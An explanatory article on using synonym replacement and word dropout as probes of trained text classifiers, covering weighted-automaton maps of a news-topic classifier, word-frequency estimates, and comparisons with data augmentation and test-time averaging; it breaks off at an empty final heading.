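# Synonym replacement and word dropout as test-time probes of text classifiers

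## Why do ordinary test sentences show only part of a text classifier's behaviour?

A text classifier is a model that reads a text and gives a probability to each of a fixed set of labels. News sites can use one to sort articles by topic, and moderators can use one to flag abusive comments. A developer trains the model on labelled examples, then measures its accuracy on a test set of similar examples that were not used in training. Synonym replacement and word dropout test the trained model further by altering real sentences. Synonym replacement swaps some words for near-synonyms, while word dropout replaces some words with a placeholder meaning "unknown word". The developer runs these altered sentences, called probes, through the model to see what it does, but does not train the model on them.

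Such probes are useful because a classifier can score well on a test set that contains no mistakes but lacks the inputs that would expose the classifier's faults. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, trained a network to recognise simple email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. A search guided by the network's internal states then found, within seconds, that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling with a limit of 400 seconds found no such error.

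Natural language has far more possible inputs than email addresses do. For one type of classifier, we can roughly estimate how much ordinary test sentences miss. *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) builds a finite-state map of a classifier that sorts news titles into seven topics and labels 81% of its test titles correctly. The gaps in that map show which parts of the classifier's behaviour ordinary sentences do not reach.

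### Reading a sentence word by word

The news classifier is a recurrent network, an older design than the transformers behind today's large language models. It processes one word at a time and keeps a running record of the text so far in a vector called the hidden state. *DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) explains that at step t the network combines the previous hidden state h(t−1) with the new word x(t) to produce a new hidden state h(t). Another layer turns h(t) into one score per label, and the softmax function rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

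Users normally look only at the probabilities that follow the last word, but the network can produce them after every word. The resulting sequence is the sentence's output trace. For example, the title "recipes for health roasted leeks", from Zhang, Du and colleagues (2021), *Decision-Guided Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, has the correct label health, and the other six labels include US and business. Its output trace has five entries, one after each word, and each entry contains seven probabilities, one for each label. A reader would expect the early entries to favour no label strongly and the third to lean towards health. Anyone who can see the model's probabilities can record the trace without access to the hidden state.

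### From output traces to a map

Probabilities are continuous, so entries from two traces will rarely match exactly. To get a finite map, Wei and colleagues cluster the outputs from every step of every sentence with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the cluster with the nearest average. Each cluster is an abstract state. Its average, or centre, can be read as a description of the state, such as "almost certainly health" or "torn between US and business". Wei and colleagues used 40 clusters for the news classifier and 20 for a second classifier, which flags toxic comments on Wikipedia's talk pages.

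Each time the classifier reads a word, its output either moves to another abstract state or stays in the same one. Either way, this is a transition, recorded as the state before, the word, and the state after. A square table holds the transition counts for each word, with a row for each state before and a column for each state after. In a three-state example from the same paper, the classifier read the word four times in state 1, staying there once and moving to state 2 three times. The first row of counts is therefore 1, 3, 0, and dividing by the row's total gives probabilities of 0.25, 0.75, 0. The classifier read the word twice in state 2, and that row becomes 0.5, 0.5, 0. It never read the word in state 3, so the third row of counts is 0, 0, 0. This is called a missing row, and it can't be converted to probabilities because its total is zero.

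The tables for all the words, together with a starting state and the list of centres, make up a weighted automaton. To run it on a sentence, we put all the weight on the starting state, multiply by each word's matrix in turn, and average the centres using the final weights. In symbols this is I · E(w₁) · E(w₂) ⋯ E(wₙ) · F, where I is the starting vector, E(w) is the matrix for word w, and F is the column of centres. *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata* (Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian, 2018) uses a more general definition in which the weights can be any real numbers, whereas each completed row in the maps considered here is a set of probabilities.

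For the title about leeks, Zhang and colleagues extracted an automaton of 42 states and printed the part of the matrix for "health" that covers the three states the word affects most. They describe each state by how often each label was the classifier's top choice there, which differs slightly from averaging the label probabilities.

| State before "health" | To q0 | To q1 | To q2 | Main labels in the state before |
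|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.42 | US 0.47, business 0.30 |
| q1 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.83 | US 0.40, business 0.29, health 0.25 |
| q2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | health 0.94, business 0.03 |

After "recipes for", 0.89 of the weight is in q0 and 0.03 in q1, with the rest in states outside the table. The word "health" moves all the weight out of q0 and leaves 0.54 in q1 and 0.44 in q2. Averaging the labels by these weights gives health a score of about 0.55, compared with a little over 0.2 for US. The matrix also shows that once the classifier is in q2, where it predicts health with high confidence, reading "health" keeps it there.

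People can learn a lot from a map of this kind. Wang and colleagues built an interactive tool around a similar state diagram, made by clustering hidden states instead of outputs, and tested it with 28 programmers. Those who used it identified the causes of wrong predictions more accurately than those who used LIME, a popular tool that explains one prediction at a time. Wei and colleagues used their matrices to rank the words that push the news classifier hardest towards each topic. The list for sport starts with "players", "lockout" and "rangers". The list for health starts with "disease" and "crackers". The second word looks like a quirk of the training titles, which a developer would want to know about.

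The map is still a simplification. Ayache and colleagues warn that weighted automata become hard to read as the number of states grows. The automaton also loses information. Two half-read sentences can give nearly the same probabilities even though the network's hidden states differ, so the next word may affect them differently. The automaton puts both sentences in one abstract state and averages over that difference.

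### Why not ask the classifier about everything?

Exact learning algorithms build automata with no missing rows by selecting their own queries instead of relying on available sentences. The best known, Angluin's L*, proposes an automaton only when every state has an outgoing transition for every letter. It uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the target accepts a particular string, and a trained network can answer it by classifying the string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton matches the target and, if it does not, requests a string on which they differ. A network cannot answer that directly, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by comparing the proposed automaton with a coarse partition of the network's hidden states.

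This works very well for small formal languages. On seven standard test languages with a two-letter alphabet, Weiss and colleagues recovered the correct automaton from each trained network in under two seconds. Tiny alphabets also make other kinds of extraction easy. For a parity task, *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) treats each distinct hidden vector as a state and follows each symbol to the next state.

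L* needs a large table for a news vocabulary, because it stores an entry for every combination of state, letter and test suffix (a string that it appends to tell states apart). If the "letters" are the 20,317 distinct words of the news dataset and there are 40 states, each suffix requires 812,680 entries. A fast computer could fill that table once, but disagreements between the automaton and the network keep adding suffixes and states, and a network with complicated behaviour keeps producing disagreements. Even for the email network, which had an alphabet of only 38 characters, L* had reached an automaton of 134 states after 178 seconds, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to random.

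Other groups also found that query learning was slow with larger alphabets. Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2020) extended it to weighted automata in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*. Their runs took around 300 seconds with 4 symbols in the simplest setting and came close to the 10,000-second limit in several settings with 15. Zhang and colleagues compared a query learner with clustering on networks trained for sequence prediction. On a dataset with 27 symbols, the query learner's automaton agreed with the network 37% of the time after 488 seconds, while clustering reached 88% in 38 seconds. With 60 symbols, the largest alphabet in the comparison, the basic version of clustering agreed 36% of the time against 41% for the query learner, but it took 9 seconds instead of 1,073.

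Clustering is the practical choice for natural language, and Wei and colleagues estimate that its running time grows only in proportion to the amount of text. But the map contains only the transitions that the sentences happened to trigger.

### How often does the classifier meet a typical word?

Word frequencies are so uneven that most words very seldom appear in ordinary test sentences. *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech* quotes a figure that 0.3% of the distinct words of English account for half of all running words. The usual approximation is Zipf's law, which Lestrade (2017), in *Unzipping Zipf's law*, writes as a constant divided by rank: if the most common word occurs C times, the second most common occurs C/2 times, and the word at rank i occurs C/i times.

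Wei and colleagues use the law to estimate how often the median word occurs. Suppose a dataset has N running words and m distinct ones. The counts of all the distinct words must add up to N, so

C × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m) = N.

The sum in brackets is roughly ln m, the natural logarithm of m, which makes C about N/ln m. The median word has rank m/2, and dividing C by m/2 gives its count:

2N / (m ln m).

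The news dataset has N = 205,927 and m = 20,317, so the estimate is 411,854 / (20,317 × log 20,317), or about 2.04. This means half of the vocabulary occurs about twice or less. Words occur ten times on average only because a few are very common.

Zipf's law is only an approximation. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf’s Law in English Texts*, fitted three versions of it to more than 30,000 books, and one version gave an acceptable fit across the whole range of frequencies for just over 40% of them. The departures matter most for the most common and the rarest words. *Zipf’s, Heaps’ and Taylor’s Laws* describes how the counts of very rare words fall faster than the simple law predicts. This does not weaken the argument here, because a steeper fall would make the median word even rarer. Approximating the sum by ln m also makes little difference, since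 a more exact value lowers the estimate from 2.04 to about 1.93.

Each word's matrix has 40 rows, one for each abstract state. About half of the vocabulary occurs at most twice, so each of these words is missing at least 38 rows. The whole map has 20,317 × 40 = 812,680 rows. Even if every word appeared in as many different states as its count allowed, Zipf's law implies that the dataset could fill only about 12% of them. The true share must be lower, because words tend to appear repeatedly in the same states. Many of the filled rows also rest on very few observations. A single observation produces a row with one entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere, as if the classifier always made that transition.

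This matters because rare words, taken together, appear often in sentences. Under Zipf's law the less common half of the vocabulary supplies about 7% of running words, so a ten-word title has roughly even odds of containing at least one of them. *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages* (Wei, Zhang and Sun, 2022) measures the effect by the consistency rate, the share of test sentences on which the automaton and the classifier choose the same label. When the missing rows of a word's matrix were left at zero, the weight in those states vanished as soon as the word came up, and the rate was 26% for news titles and 57% for comments. Rules that fill the empty rows from similar states raise these figures a good deal, but the filled rows are still guesses about what the classifier would do. The rankings of influential words rest partly on such guesses,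 since they use every row of a word's matrix.

### Rare words and unusual states

A missing row means only that we haven't observed the classifier's behaviour in that case. The behaviour is already fixed, because the classifier will return probabilities for any word in its vocabulary after any beginning, but ordinary sentences don't reveal it. This happens in two different situations.

One gap in ordinary test sentences is their coverage of rare words. If a word appears in only two titles out of thousands, we observe almost nothing of how the classifier responds to it, even in ordinary contexts. Adding more text of the same kind helps only slowly, because most of the added words will be common.

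The other is a common word in an unusual state. By the Zipf estimate, the hundredth most common word in the news dataset occurs about 200 times, which would be more than enough to fill 40 rows if its occurrences were spread evenly. They are uneven because words tend to appear in titles on related topics. "Gaddafi" is among the words that push the news classifier most strongly towards world news, and writers seldom use the name in a title that has so far looked like a health story. A test set of real titles will therefore rarely show whether the classifier responds sensibly to the name in that position.

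Altered sentences can reach both. Wei and colleagues give the example "I really like this movie", in which "appreciate" replaces "like" and the placeholder replaces "really". The change adds an observation of "appreciate", which may be uncommon in the dataset. The classifier also reads the ordinary, unchanged words "this" and "movie" after a beginning it would not normally encounter, and perhaps from a different abstract state.

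## How are the altered sentences made?

The example with "appreciate" illustrates a short algorithm that Wei and colleagues apply to every sentence in the dataset. Its inputs are the sentences and a vector for each word in the vocabulary. A word vector is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that a program has learned from text so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. To compare two words, the algorithm computes the Euclidean distance between their vectors by subtracting one list from the other, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root.

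Each word gets a list of five candidates, the words in the vocabulary that lie closest to it. Wei and colleagues call these its synonyms and consider five few enough to preserve the sense of a sentence, although the algorithm measures only distance. It then deals with the words of a sentence one at a time:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below 0.4, swap the word for one of its five candidates, chosen at random.
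2. If the word was not swapped, draw a second number. If this one is below 0.2, replace the word with the unknown-word token.
3. Otherwise, leave the word alone.

In "I really like this movie", the first draw for "like" falls below 0.4, so the algorithm replaces it with "appreciate" from the list. The first draw leaves "really" unchanged, but the second replaces it with the unknown-word token. The other three words stay the same. Each word can stay as it is, become any of five candidates or become the unknown-word token, so a five-word sentence has 7⁵ = 16,807 possible versions. The version in this example would come up about once in 940 attempts.

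### Heavy edits

The second draw applies only to words that the first leaves unchanged, so the unknown-word token replaces an average of 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of words rather than 20%. On average, a neighbour replaces another 40%, and the remaining 48% stay the same. The probability that a ten-word title stays unchanged is 0.48¹⁰, or about 0.065%. About 72% of ten-word titles get at least one unknown-word token.

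These are heavy edits by the standards of data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies to a training set. Jason Wei and Zou (2019) describe a popular recipe for it in *EDA*. They tried changing between 5% and 50% of the words in a sentence and found that about 10% worked best for training. Replacing many more words with synonyms made the trained classifiers worse, probably, they suggest, because it turned the sentence into a different one. At 10%, one word changes in a ten-word title, while the algorithm of Zeming Wei and colleagues changes more than five.

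Heavy edits do have an advantage when the altered sentences serve as probes rather than training examples. A recurrent classifier reads from left to right, so its outputs for an altered sentence are exactly the same as for the original until the first changed word. Every transition from that word on is a new observation. With the 2023 settings, an altered ten-word title repeats on average only 0.92 of the original's ten transitions. If just one word were changed, at a random position, the copy would repeat 4.5 on average. Heavy editing therefore yields about nine new transitions per title instead of five or six, but it alters more than five times as many words, so a developer who wants to keep sentences natural could edit much more lightly and make up the difference with extra copies.

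### Which words appear more often?

One purpose of the altered sentences is to show the classifier rare words more often, and the algorithm does this only for some of them. A word keeps 48% of its own occurrences in each altered copy of the dataset. It also gains occurrences whenever the algorithm picks it to replace another word. Since each candidate has a 0.4 ÷ 5 = 0.08 chance of replacing the word that lists it, the expected count in one altered copy is

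0.48 × (its own count) + 0.08 × (the total count of all words that list it as a candidate).

Suppose a word occurs twice in the news dataset and is a candidate replacement for only one other word, which occurs 200 times. Its expected count after alteration is 0.96 + 16, or about 17. If the other word also occurs only twice, the expected count is 1.12, which is below the original 2. A word's expected count is higher than its original count only if the words that list it as a candidate occur, in total, more than 6.5 times as often as it does.

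Every word has five nearest neighbours, but some words may not be among the five nearest neighbours of any other word. A rare word of this kind appears about half as often in the altered copy as in the original, because the algorithm can replace it but never insert it anywhere new.

The unknown-word token gains the most occurrences, filling about 24,700 positions in one altered copy of the news dataset. By the Zipf estimate, the most common real word starts with only about 20,000 occurrences, and fewer than half of them remain, not counting any added when it replaces other words.

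### The 2022 version

The group's first version of the algorithm, from 2022, replaced the i-th most frequent word with probability 1/(i + 1) rather than at a fixed rate. The most common word had a 1/2 chance of replacement, the second most common 1/3, and the hundredth about 1%. The 2022 paper describes this probability as negatively correlated with a word's frequency, but the correlation is positive, because rarer words have a higher i and the probability shrinks as i grows. The word "frequency" may be a mistake for "rank".

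The formula still suits the stated aim of making uncommon words appear more often. A very common word can lose some occurrences because the classifier has already read it in many contexts, and most of the neighbours that could replace it are less common. Mostly replacing rare words, as the description implies, would have removed the few examples of them that existed.

Its reach is small, however. Under Zipf's law the word at rank i makes up 1/(i × S) of the text, where S is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … over the whole vocabulary, about 10.5 for the news titles. Multiplying by the replacement probability and adding over all ranks gives the share of the text that the 2022 algorithm replaces:

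(1/S) × [1/(1×2) + 1/(2×3) + 1/(3×4) + …] ≈ 1/S ≈ 9.5%.

The sum in square brackets is almost exactly 1, since each term 1/(i(i + 1)) equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1) and nearly everything cancels. The first term is 1/2, so half of all replacements fall on the most common word. The ten most common words account for 91%. In English these are mostly words like "the", "to" and "in", whose neighbours tend to be other grammatical words.

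Past about rank 140, a word is replaced less than once on average in a pass through the news dataset. With five candidates per word, one pass could therefore insert at most about 840 different words, or 4% of the vocabulary. The 2023 version uses a fixed rate of 0.4, which makes about 82,000 replacements per pass instead of 20,000 and spreads them over the whole vocabulary, but it replaces rare words as readily as common ones.

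A third possibility is to let the rate depend on the words that usually appear next to a given word. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) did this in *Data Noising as Smoothing in Neural Network Language Models* when training models to predict the next word. They multiplied a base rate by the number of different words that follow a given word, divided by the number of times the word occurs. "Humpty" is nearly always followed by "Dumpty", so their rule seldom alters it. They also preferred to insert words that appear after many different words, so they seldom inserted "Francisco", which nearly always follows "San".

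Both choices make sense for training, where the model should learn such pairs, but would be poor for probing. "Dumpty" has missing rows because it seldom follows any word but "Humpty" in the classifier's input, and an altered sentence can fill those rows only by breaking up the pair.

### Where the replacement words come from

The oldest source of synonyms is a thesaurus. Wei and Zou use WordNet, a database of English words that people have grouped by meaning, and skip very common words such as "the" and "of". Each synonym shares at least one sense with the original word, but that may not be the sense used in the sentence. In one of Wei and Zou's examples, "the back roads of life" becomes "the backward road of life", where "backward" fits a different sense of "back".

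Coverage is the larger problem for a probe. As *Contextual Augmentation* (2018) points out, few words have an exact or near-exact synonym, so a thesaurus can replace only a small part of the vocabulary. News titles are full of names, such as "Gaddafi" and "Djokovic", that have no synonyms. A thesaurus may also supply a word outside the classifier's vocabulary. The classifier would then read it as the unknown-word token, and the developer would have recorded word dropout as synonym replacement.

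Word vectors avoid both difficulties if the candidate replacements must come from the classifier's own vocabulary, as in the algorithm of Wei and colleagues. Every word, including names and slang, then has five candidates. *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter, 2021) adds that vectors also work for languages that have plenty of text but no large thesaurus.

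The drawback is that each word has one vector for all its uses. *Data Augmentation Approaches in Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this ambiguity as a limitation of the approach. "Like" has the same five candidates in "I like this movie" and "it looks like rain", so the algorithm can produce "it looks appreciate rain". That sentence may be a new kind of input for the classifier, but it is hardly a paraphrase. The algorithm also sets no limit on distance, so a word with no close neighbours still gets five candidates. Some of the systems that Bayer and colleagues survey set a minimum similarity or require the replacement to be the same part of speech.

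Results also depend on which vectors the developer uses. Bayer and colleagues report a case in hate speech detection where the same replacement method raised a classifier's score by 1.0 point with one set of vectors and lowered it by 22.7 points with another. This was a training experiment, but it shows how different the resulting sentences can be.

Wei and colleagues do not specify which word vectors they use to find candidate replacements. If the vectors are the classifier's own, neighbouring words are ones it already represents similarly, so swapping them should seldom change its output unexpectedly. General-purpose vectors, such as GloVe, reflect how words are used in text at large, so they can place together two words that the classifier treats very differently. Swapping such words reveals more about the classifier.

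Word vectors often place opposites such as "fantastic" and "horrible" near each other because they appear in the same contexts. Counter-fitting addresses this by adjusting the vectors so that synonyms move closer together and antonyms move apart. According to Bayer and colleagues, it also leaves considerably fewer candidate replacements, so a probe that used it would preserve meaning better but test fewer variations.

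Masked language models choose replacements that suit the sentence. The developer hides a word, and a model such as BERT uses the words on both sides to predict what could fill the gap. *TinyBERT* (2019) combines this method with word vectors to make training data for a small model. It replaces each word with probability 0.4, the same rate as in the 2023 algorithm, and picks from 15 candidates. BERT supplies the candidates for words that its vocabulary keeps whole, and GloVe word vectors supply them for words that BERT's vocabulary splits into fragments.

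A gap-filling model would not write "it looks appreciate rain", but the words it suggests do not necessarily share the original word's meaning, so a positive review could become a negative one. Some researchers therefore give the model the sentence's correct label as a further clue. Fluency also has a drawback for probing, because a model that favours likely words will tend to suggest common ones in familiar positions, where the map already has the most data.

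A developer can also generate candidates freely and then filter them. *A Comprehensive Study on NLP Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) takes replacements from WordNet, from the five nearest words in a set of vectors called FastText, or from BERT, and then uses BERT to compare the new sentence with the original. A filter like this removes sentences whose meaning has changed too much. It would probably also remove many of the strangest beginnings, which are the most likely to put the classifier into an unusual state.

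A word can be replaced with a random word instead of a synonym. Xie and colleagues also tried this, drawing words in proportion to their frequency. *Distilling Task-Specific Knowledge from BERT into Simple Neural Networks* (2019) draws in the same way, but only from words with the same part of speech as the original, so that a noun replaces a noun. Random words break up familiar phrases effectively, but because both methods favor frequent words, they would seldom test rare ones. A probe designed for coverage could draw evenly from the whole vocabulary instead, but the resulting sentences would have no clear meaning.

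### What replaces a dropped word

The unknown-word token keeps the sentence at its original length, so each step of the altered sentence's output trace lines up with a step of the original's, and a developer can see where the two diverge. The token also gets its own transition matrix, which the map can later use for words outside the vocabulary. Without altered sentences, the map might have no matrix for those words. How well the token's matrix works for them depends on whether the classifier learned anything about the token in training.

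Deletion removes the word, as in one of Wei and Zou's four operations. If we delete "really" from the example, the classifier reads "like" straight after "I". Only real words remain, so the probe doesn't depend on how the classifier handles a placeholder. A short deletion can leave a good sentence, as it does here, but it can also break one. Wei and Zou's sample sentence loses "comedy played", leaving "superior human out on the roads". Deletion also shortens the output trace, so its steps no longer line up with the original's, and it adds no observations of unknown words.

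Other placeholders are used much like the unknown-word token, but the model represents them differently. Xie and colleagues used a blank, written as an underscore, and traced the general idea to several papers from 2015 that randomly set word vectors to zero. A vector of zeros gives the network no information about the word, whereas a token has its own vector, which may resemble those of real words. BERT has a mask token, which appeared constantly in its training to fill gaps. *Distilling Task-Specific Knowledge from BERT into Simple Neural Networks* treats BERT's mask token and a small network's unknown-word token as counterparts when both models receive the same altered sentence. The tokens had different roles in training, however, so a difference between the models' outputs could come from the placeholders rather than the missing word.

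### How many copies to make

The printed algorithm makes one altered copy of each sentence, while recipes for training data usually make more. Wei and Zou recommend 16 copies per sentence for a training set of 500 examples and 4 for a set of 5,000 or more, and *TinyBERT* uses 20.

Making more copies of a sentence tests more of the candidate replacements. With the 2023 settings, one copy includes an average of 0.4 of the five candidates at each position, four copies include 1.4, and 20 copies include 4.1. A developer would need 36 copies for a 95% chance of seeing a given candidate at a given position. Running time grows in proportion to the number of copies, which matters little for short titles and a small recurrent network but more for a large model.

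Some copies may be identical. *Probabilistic Linguistic Knowledge and Token-level Text Augmentation* (2023) notes that this happens when a word has no synonym available or a later edit reverses an earlier one, and its program prevents such duplicates. Heavy edits make duplicates rare in long sentences, but a three-word comment has an 11% chance of passing through the 2023 algorithm unchanged. A duplicate increases the transition counts without adding information, so a row can appear to rest on more evidence than it does.

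Wei and colleagues also leave it unclear whether they keep the original sentences. In their analysis of running time, they give the size of the enlarged dataset as (t + 1)N, where N is the size of the original and t is the number of altered copies, so the extra N must be the originals. But the printed algorithm starts with an empty set, adds the altered sentences and returns only those.

Building and testing the most accurate map for Wikipedia comments took 211 seconds with the original sentences and 315 seconds with the enlarged dataset, which suggests that the enlarged dataset contains more text, not just different text. The evidence is weak, because for news titles the time rose only from 78 to 85 seconds. The code is public on GitHub, and the scripts that build the dataset should show whether this is right.

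What the map describes depends on whether it includes the original sentences and how many altered copies it uses. With one altered copy and no originals, words keep on average less than half of their natural occurrences, and almost every title contains an edit. With the originals and one copy, half of the sentences are original. With the originals and 20 copies, that share falls below 5%. Because the map pools all its transition counts, the altered sentences would then outweigh the originals even in rows that original text had already filled. A developer could prevent this by using altered sentences only for the missing rows, or by giving each altered observation a smaller weight.

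## Why alter sentences after training instead of during it?

Researchers most often add altered sentences to the training set, which changes the model. They can also leave a trained model as it is and run several altered versions of a sentence through it. They then either combine the outputs into one answer, which is called averaging, or record each output separately, which is called probing.

| Use | What the edits change | What stays fixed | What the developer measures |
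|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's weights | The test sentences and the type of model | Accuracy on unaltered test sentences, with and without the edits |
| Averaging | The final answer to each sentence | The model's weights | Accuracy of the combined answer against the ordinary one |
| Probing | Only the input | The model's weights | The model's response to each altered sentence |

A bad edit also does more harm in some uses than in others. In training, an altered sentence keeps the original's label, so an edit that turns a positive review into a negative one trains the model on a wrong label. Averaging has a similar weakness, because a correct answer for the altered sentence may be wrong for the original. A developer who only wants transitions for a map doesn't need labels. "It looks appreciate rain" has no obvious correct label, but the classifier's output after each word still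 shows how the classifier behaves.

### Training on altered sentences

In an early example of altering sentences during training, Zhang and LeCun (2015) replaced words with synonyms from a thesaurus to train the networks in *Text Understanding from Scratch*, which read text as a string of characters. They made the probability of replacing r words proportional to 0.5^r, so each extra replacement halved the probability. Texts of up to 1,014 characters therefore had an average of one replacement if r can be zero, or two if it can't. The thesaurus ranked synonyms by how close they were to a word's most common meaning, and a similar rule favoured the higher-ranked ones.

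The effects on accuracy were small. Zhang and LeCun trained a large and a small network on each of five English tasks, with and without the thesaurus. Accuracy rose in seven of the ten comparisons, fell in two and stayed the same in one. The changes ranged from a loss of 0.57 points to a gain of 0.86, and averaged a gain of about 0.26. The smallest training set had 120,000 texts, and Zhang and LeCun noted that models trained on such large datasets hardly needed the extra sentences.

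Augmentation during training helps more when the training set is small. Wei and Zou's method, EDA ("easy data augmentation"), replaces words with synonyms, inserts synonyms at random places, swaps words and deletes words. They tested it on five classification tasks with recurrent and convolutional networks. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 points when the networks had 500 training examples, but by only 0.8 points with the full training sets. With EDA and half of the training data, average accuracy was 88.6%, slightly above the best average without EDA (88.3%, using all the data).

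These networks started each task with almost no prior training. Wei and Zou doubted that EDA would much improve models such as BERT, which have already learned from a large amount of general text.

### Do the edits still help pretrained models?

Adding altered copies to a training set gives the model new wording, but also more training steps in each pass through the data. Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024), in *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario*, separated the two effects by training BERT on exact duplicates as well as on altered copies. With 20 starting examples, BERT's average score over five tasks was 56.6 without extra sentences, 57.8 with EDA and 57.6 with duplicates. With 10 examples, all three scores were within 0.2 points of 51. Adding real examples instead raised the average to 70.7 with 20 starting examples and 66.1 with 10.

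Piedboeuf and Langlais first tuned BERT carefully and trained it for longer than earlier studies had. This alone improved on the published baseline in six of seven comparisons. They also tested a setting with no spare labelled examples for deciding when to stop training. In that setting, EDA scored 49.1 and the plain baseline 47.9, but duplicated training examples scored 49.6. The results cover only BERT and short texts, but they suggest that much of the gain in older studies came from extra training steps.

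Extra weight updates may also explain newer results that look better for EDA. In *Transplant Then Regenerate* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained ModernBERT, an updated version of BERT, on ten examples per class. Adding three EDA copies of each example raised accuracy by 4.4 points on film reviews, 2.7 on question types and 3.8 on user commands. Adding real examples instead raised it by 13.1, 23.5 and 10.1 points. Every model trained for eight passes in batches of eight, so the film review model had about 24 weight updates with the 20 original examples alone and 80 with the EDA copies added. The comparison didn't include a model trained on unaltered duplicates, which would have shown how much the extra updates contributed.

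The benefit also depends on the type of classifier. In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification on Small Datasets through Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning*, Mayaleh and Mayaleh (2026) made one altered copy of each of 5,000 film reviews. EDA helped logistic regression and random forests, which are older classifiers without pretraining, more than it helped BERT. BERT gained most consistently from replacements a language model chose to fit the context.

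Replacing words in training sentences is cheap and often works as well as paraphrasing the sentences in full. *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification* (Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky, 2024) compared the two approaches in 267,300 training runs. Paraphrases from large language models had a clear advantage only with about 5 to 20 original examples per class. A batch of these paraphrases cost about $5, compared with $0.30 for the same batch made by inserting words with BERT.

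The evidence is less favourable for language models themselves. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) reports that replacing some tokens (words or pieces of words) with random ones reduced the damage from training on the same text too many times, but also biased the models from the start. The benefit was smaller for a model with 336 million parameters than for one with 134 million. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that applying EDA to large language models often makes them worse, because it changes token frequencies and disrupts connections between distant parts of a text.

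A developer who fine-tunes a pretrained classifier can therefore expect word edits to add at most a few points, mainly when examples are scarce, and should check whether duplicating examples works just as well. The same edited sentences can still be used as probes, because a sentence that adds nothing to BERT's training may show how BERT responds to an unusual phrase.

### Averaging over several versions

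Averaging is usually called "test-time augmentation", a name that makes it easy to confuse with probing. It is common in image classification, where a program averages a model's predictions for flipped or cropped versions of a photograph.

Lu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Text Classification via Test-Time Augmentation*, tried altering sentences after training, using CivilComments, a set of 448,000 online comments labeled for toxicity. They took a classifier that other researchers had trained without altered sentences and made copies of each comment, changing one random word in each copy. They then averaged the classifier's raw scores for the original comment and its copies.

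On average, a single altered copy caused more new mistakes than it corrected, and averaging it with the original brought no significant improvement for any type of edit. Four copies made with the same type of edit raised accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 points for all nine word-based methods. Sixteen copies, four from each of four methods, raised it by 0.8 to 1.0 points. Lu and colleagues also write that accuracy rose from 92.3% to as much as 93.7%, but that would be a gain of 1.4 points, larger than any in their detailed results.

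They attribute the difference between one copy and four to how often the copies agree. The overlap between copies averaged 0.51 when an edit corrected a mistake and 0.23 when it spoiled a correct answer. Helpful changes therefore tend to add up, while harmful ones tend to cancel out.

Suppose a positive score means "toxic", and the classifier correctly gives a toxic comment +0.5. One altered copy of the comment scores −0.6. Averaging these two scores gives −0.05, which wrongly labels the comment non-toxic. If three more copies score +0.4, +0.6 and +0.3, the average of all five is +0.24, so the label is correct again.

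The gain is probably real but less certain than the significance tests imply. Lu and colleagues ran these tests on ten random subsamples, each with 80% of the test comments. Any two subsamples share about 80% of their comments, so the subsamples are far from independent. The experiment also covers only one dataset and one classifier.

*Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) found similar gains with large language models, using a majority vote instead of an average. On six benchmarks, voting over paraphrases of a question raised the accuracy of Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, by 1.8 points. Voting over versions with spelling mistakes raised it by 1.2 points, even though these versions produced conflicting answers on more questions (37.8%, against 27.4% for paraphrases). The larger Claude 4.5 Opus gained only 0.25 points from paraphrases on the one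 benchmark where it was tested, and spelling mistakes lowered its accuracy.

Disagreement between answers helps averaging only if the correct answer wins the vote, but in probing it is itself a result, because a misspelt question usually still means the same to a human reader. The 37.8% disagreement rate would overstate the effect of the spelling mistakes, though, because Haiku's answers were partly random and differed on 22.8% of questions even when the wording stayed the same. A trained recurrent classifier normally computes its output probabilities without such randomness, so any difference between two output traces comes from the edit.

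### Keeping the individual responses

Some work falls between averaging and probing. *The Effects of Data Augmentation on Confidence Estimation for LLMs* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how far to trust an answer from how often altered versions of the question lead to it. If eight of ten versions give the same answer, its confidence is 0.8. Across three open models and three sets of questions, the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy was 25.2 percentage points when the original question was repeated, 21.7 with synonym replacement and 21.2 with random deletion. The model stays fixed, as in a probe, but the purpose is still to judge one answer.

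Edits that fail to improve a classifier's predictions can still work as a probe. *Where are the Hidden Gems?* (2026) tests transformers trained on posts from Stack Overflow, a programming forum, to recognise discussions of software design. The researchers inserted words from those posts as synonyms into texts from other sources, hoping that more familiar wording would improve the predictions. The predictions hardly changed, so the edits didn't help accuracy, but they showed that these classifiers were not very sensitive to such changes in wording.

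Wei and Zou also ran a probe, although they did not call it one. They trained a recurrent network on unaltered sentences, fed it nine altered copies of each test sentence and plotted the outputs of its last layer in two dimensions. The copies lay close to their originals, which Wei and Zou took as a sign that the edits had preserved the labels. But a network unaffected by the word "not" would also place a sentence close to its negation, so the plot directly shows only that the network responded to the copies and the originals in similar ways.

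### What "in the testing phase" means

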